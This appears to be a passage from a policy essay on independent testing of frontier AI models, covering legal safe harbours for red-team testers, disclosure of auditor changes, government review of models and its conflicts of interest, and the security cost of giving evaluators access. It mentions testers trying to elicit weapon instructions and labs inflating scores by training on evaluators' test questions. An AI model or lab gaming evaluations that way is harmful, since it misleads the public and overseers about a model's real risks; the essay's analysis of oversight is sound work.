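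A company's terms of use may forbid what a safety tester needs to do, such as trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon. People who test without an agreement risk losing their accounts or being sued. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith testing within agreed limits. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in 2024, along with protection against account suspension. The US cybersecurity agency already recommends that organisations make similar promises to people who look for flaws in their systems.

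Brundage and colleagues would limit safe harbour protection to testers who follow established good practice, so that a criminal could not claim to have been doing research. No one has yet measured whether a safe harbour leads AI testers to publish more adverse findings.

A safe harbour commits a lab not to sue a critical evaluator, but the lab can still decline to invite them back. In the repeated-exchange model, people stay silent because they value future access, and a safe harbour does not change how much that access is worth to them. A contract that ran for several years, or that only a third party could end, would address this more directly.

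Requiring labs to disclose changes of auditor would also help. American listed companies must announce publicly when they replace their financial auditor, and report recent disagreements with the old one. The audit provisions of the Illinois Act do not require this, so a lab could quietly replace an auditor that criticized it after a year. Audit reports must name the people who did the audit, though, so readers might notice the change if the lab did not redact the names.

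### When the government is the tester

Governments can test models without relying on AI companies for future work, but they have their own reasons to withhold information from the public. After an executive order of 2 June 2026, the Trump administration developed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before their wider release, and kept it confidential. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the president to publish it in a letter that 27 other groups signed, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. The groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but objected to a process that gave the government early access to models while keeping its standards secret. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest labs would favour those labs.

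Without the framework, the public cannot tell which dangers officials look for. If officials do not object to a model, they may have tested it thoroughly, or they may never have examined the risk a particular reader cares about.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. This does not show that anyone changed a test result, and a president's staff have good reason to want early warning of a dangerous model. But the administration had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI that June, so it had a stake in whether the centre found such models dangerous.

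Government testers can also depend on the labs. The UK institute could not test Anthropic's latest model in September because Anthropic declined to submit it. Europe's new powers remove that problem for the Commission, but officials could still go easy on a company for political reasons.

### The price of wider access

Giving more people access to a lab makes theft and leaks more likely. The most serious loss might be the model weights, which Bucknall and colleagues note can take tens of millions of dollars to produce. Suppose, for illustration, that each outsider with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak in a given year. Six outsiders would add a yearly risk of about 0.6%, and a hundred would add nearly 10%. That may be small compared with the risk from a lab's own staff, but a lab can't undo the theft of its weights.

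*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that testing live systems can also set off false alarms or interrupt real work, and that a court may be able to demand documents once a lab has shared them with an evaluator. Such disclosure is a disadvantage for the lab, but it sometimes benefits the public, since lawsuits have revealed facts about OpenAI that no evaluator reported.

Evaluators also have information to protect, such as their test questions. A lab that sees the questions could train its next model on them, which would inflate that model's score. The evaluator would then have to write new questions or publish a score that no longer meant much.

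Some remedies carry much more security risk than others. Publishing the number of planned tests, or the fact that a lab turned an evaluator away, would give a thief almost nothing. Letting an auditor read documents in a supervised room is a modest risk, and letting a permanent team inspect a model's weights is a serious one. Security is therefore a good reason to limit who can handle the weights, but not to hide how many tests a lab has run or whom it has refused.
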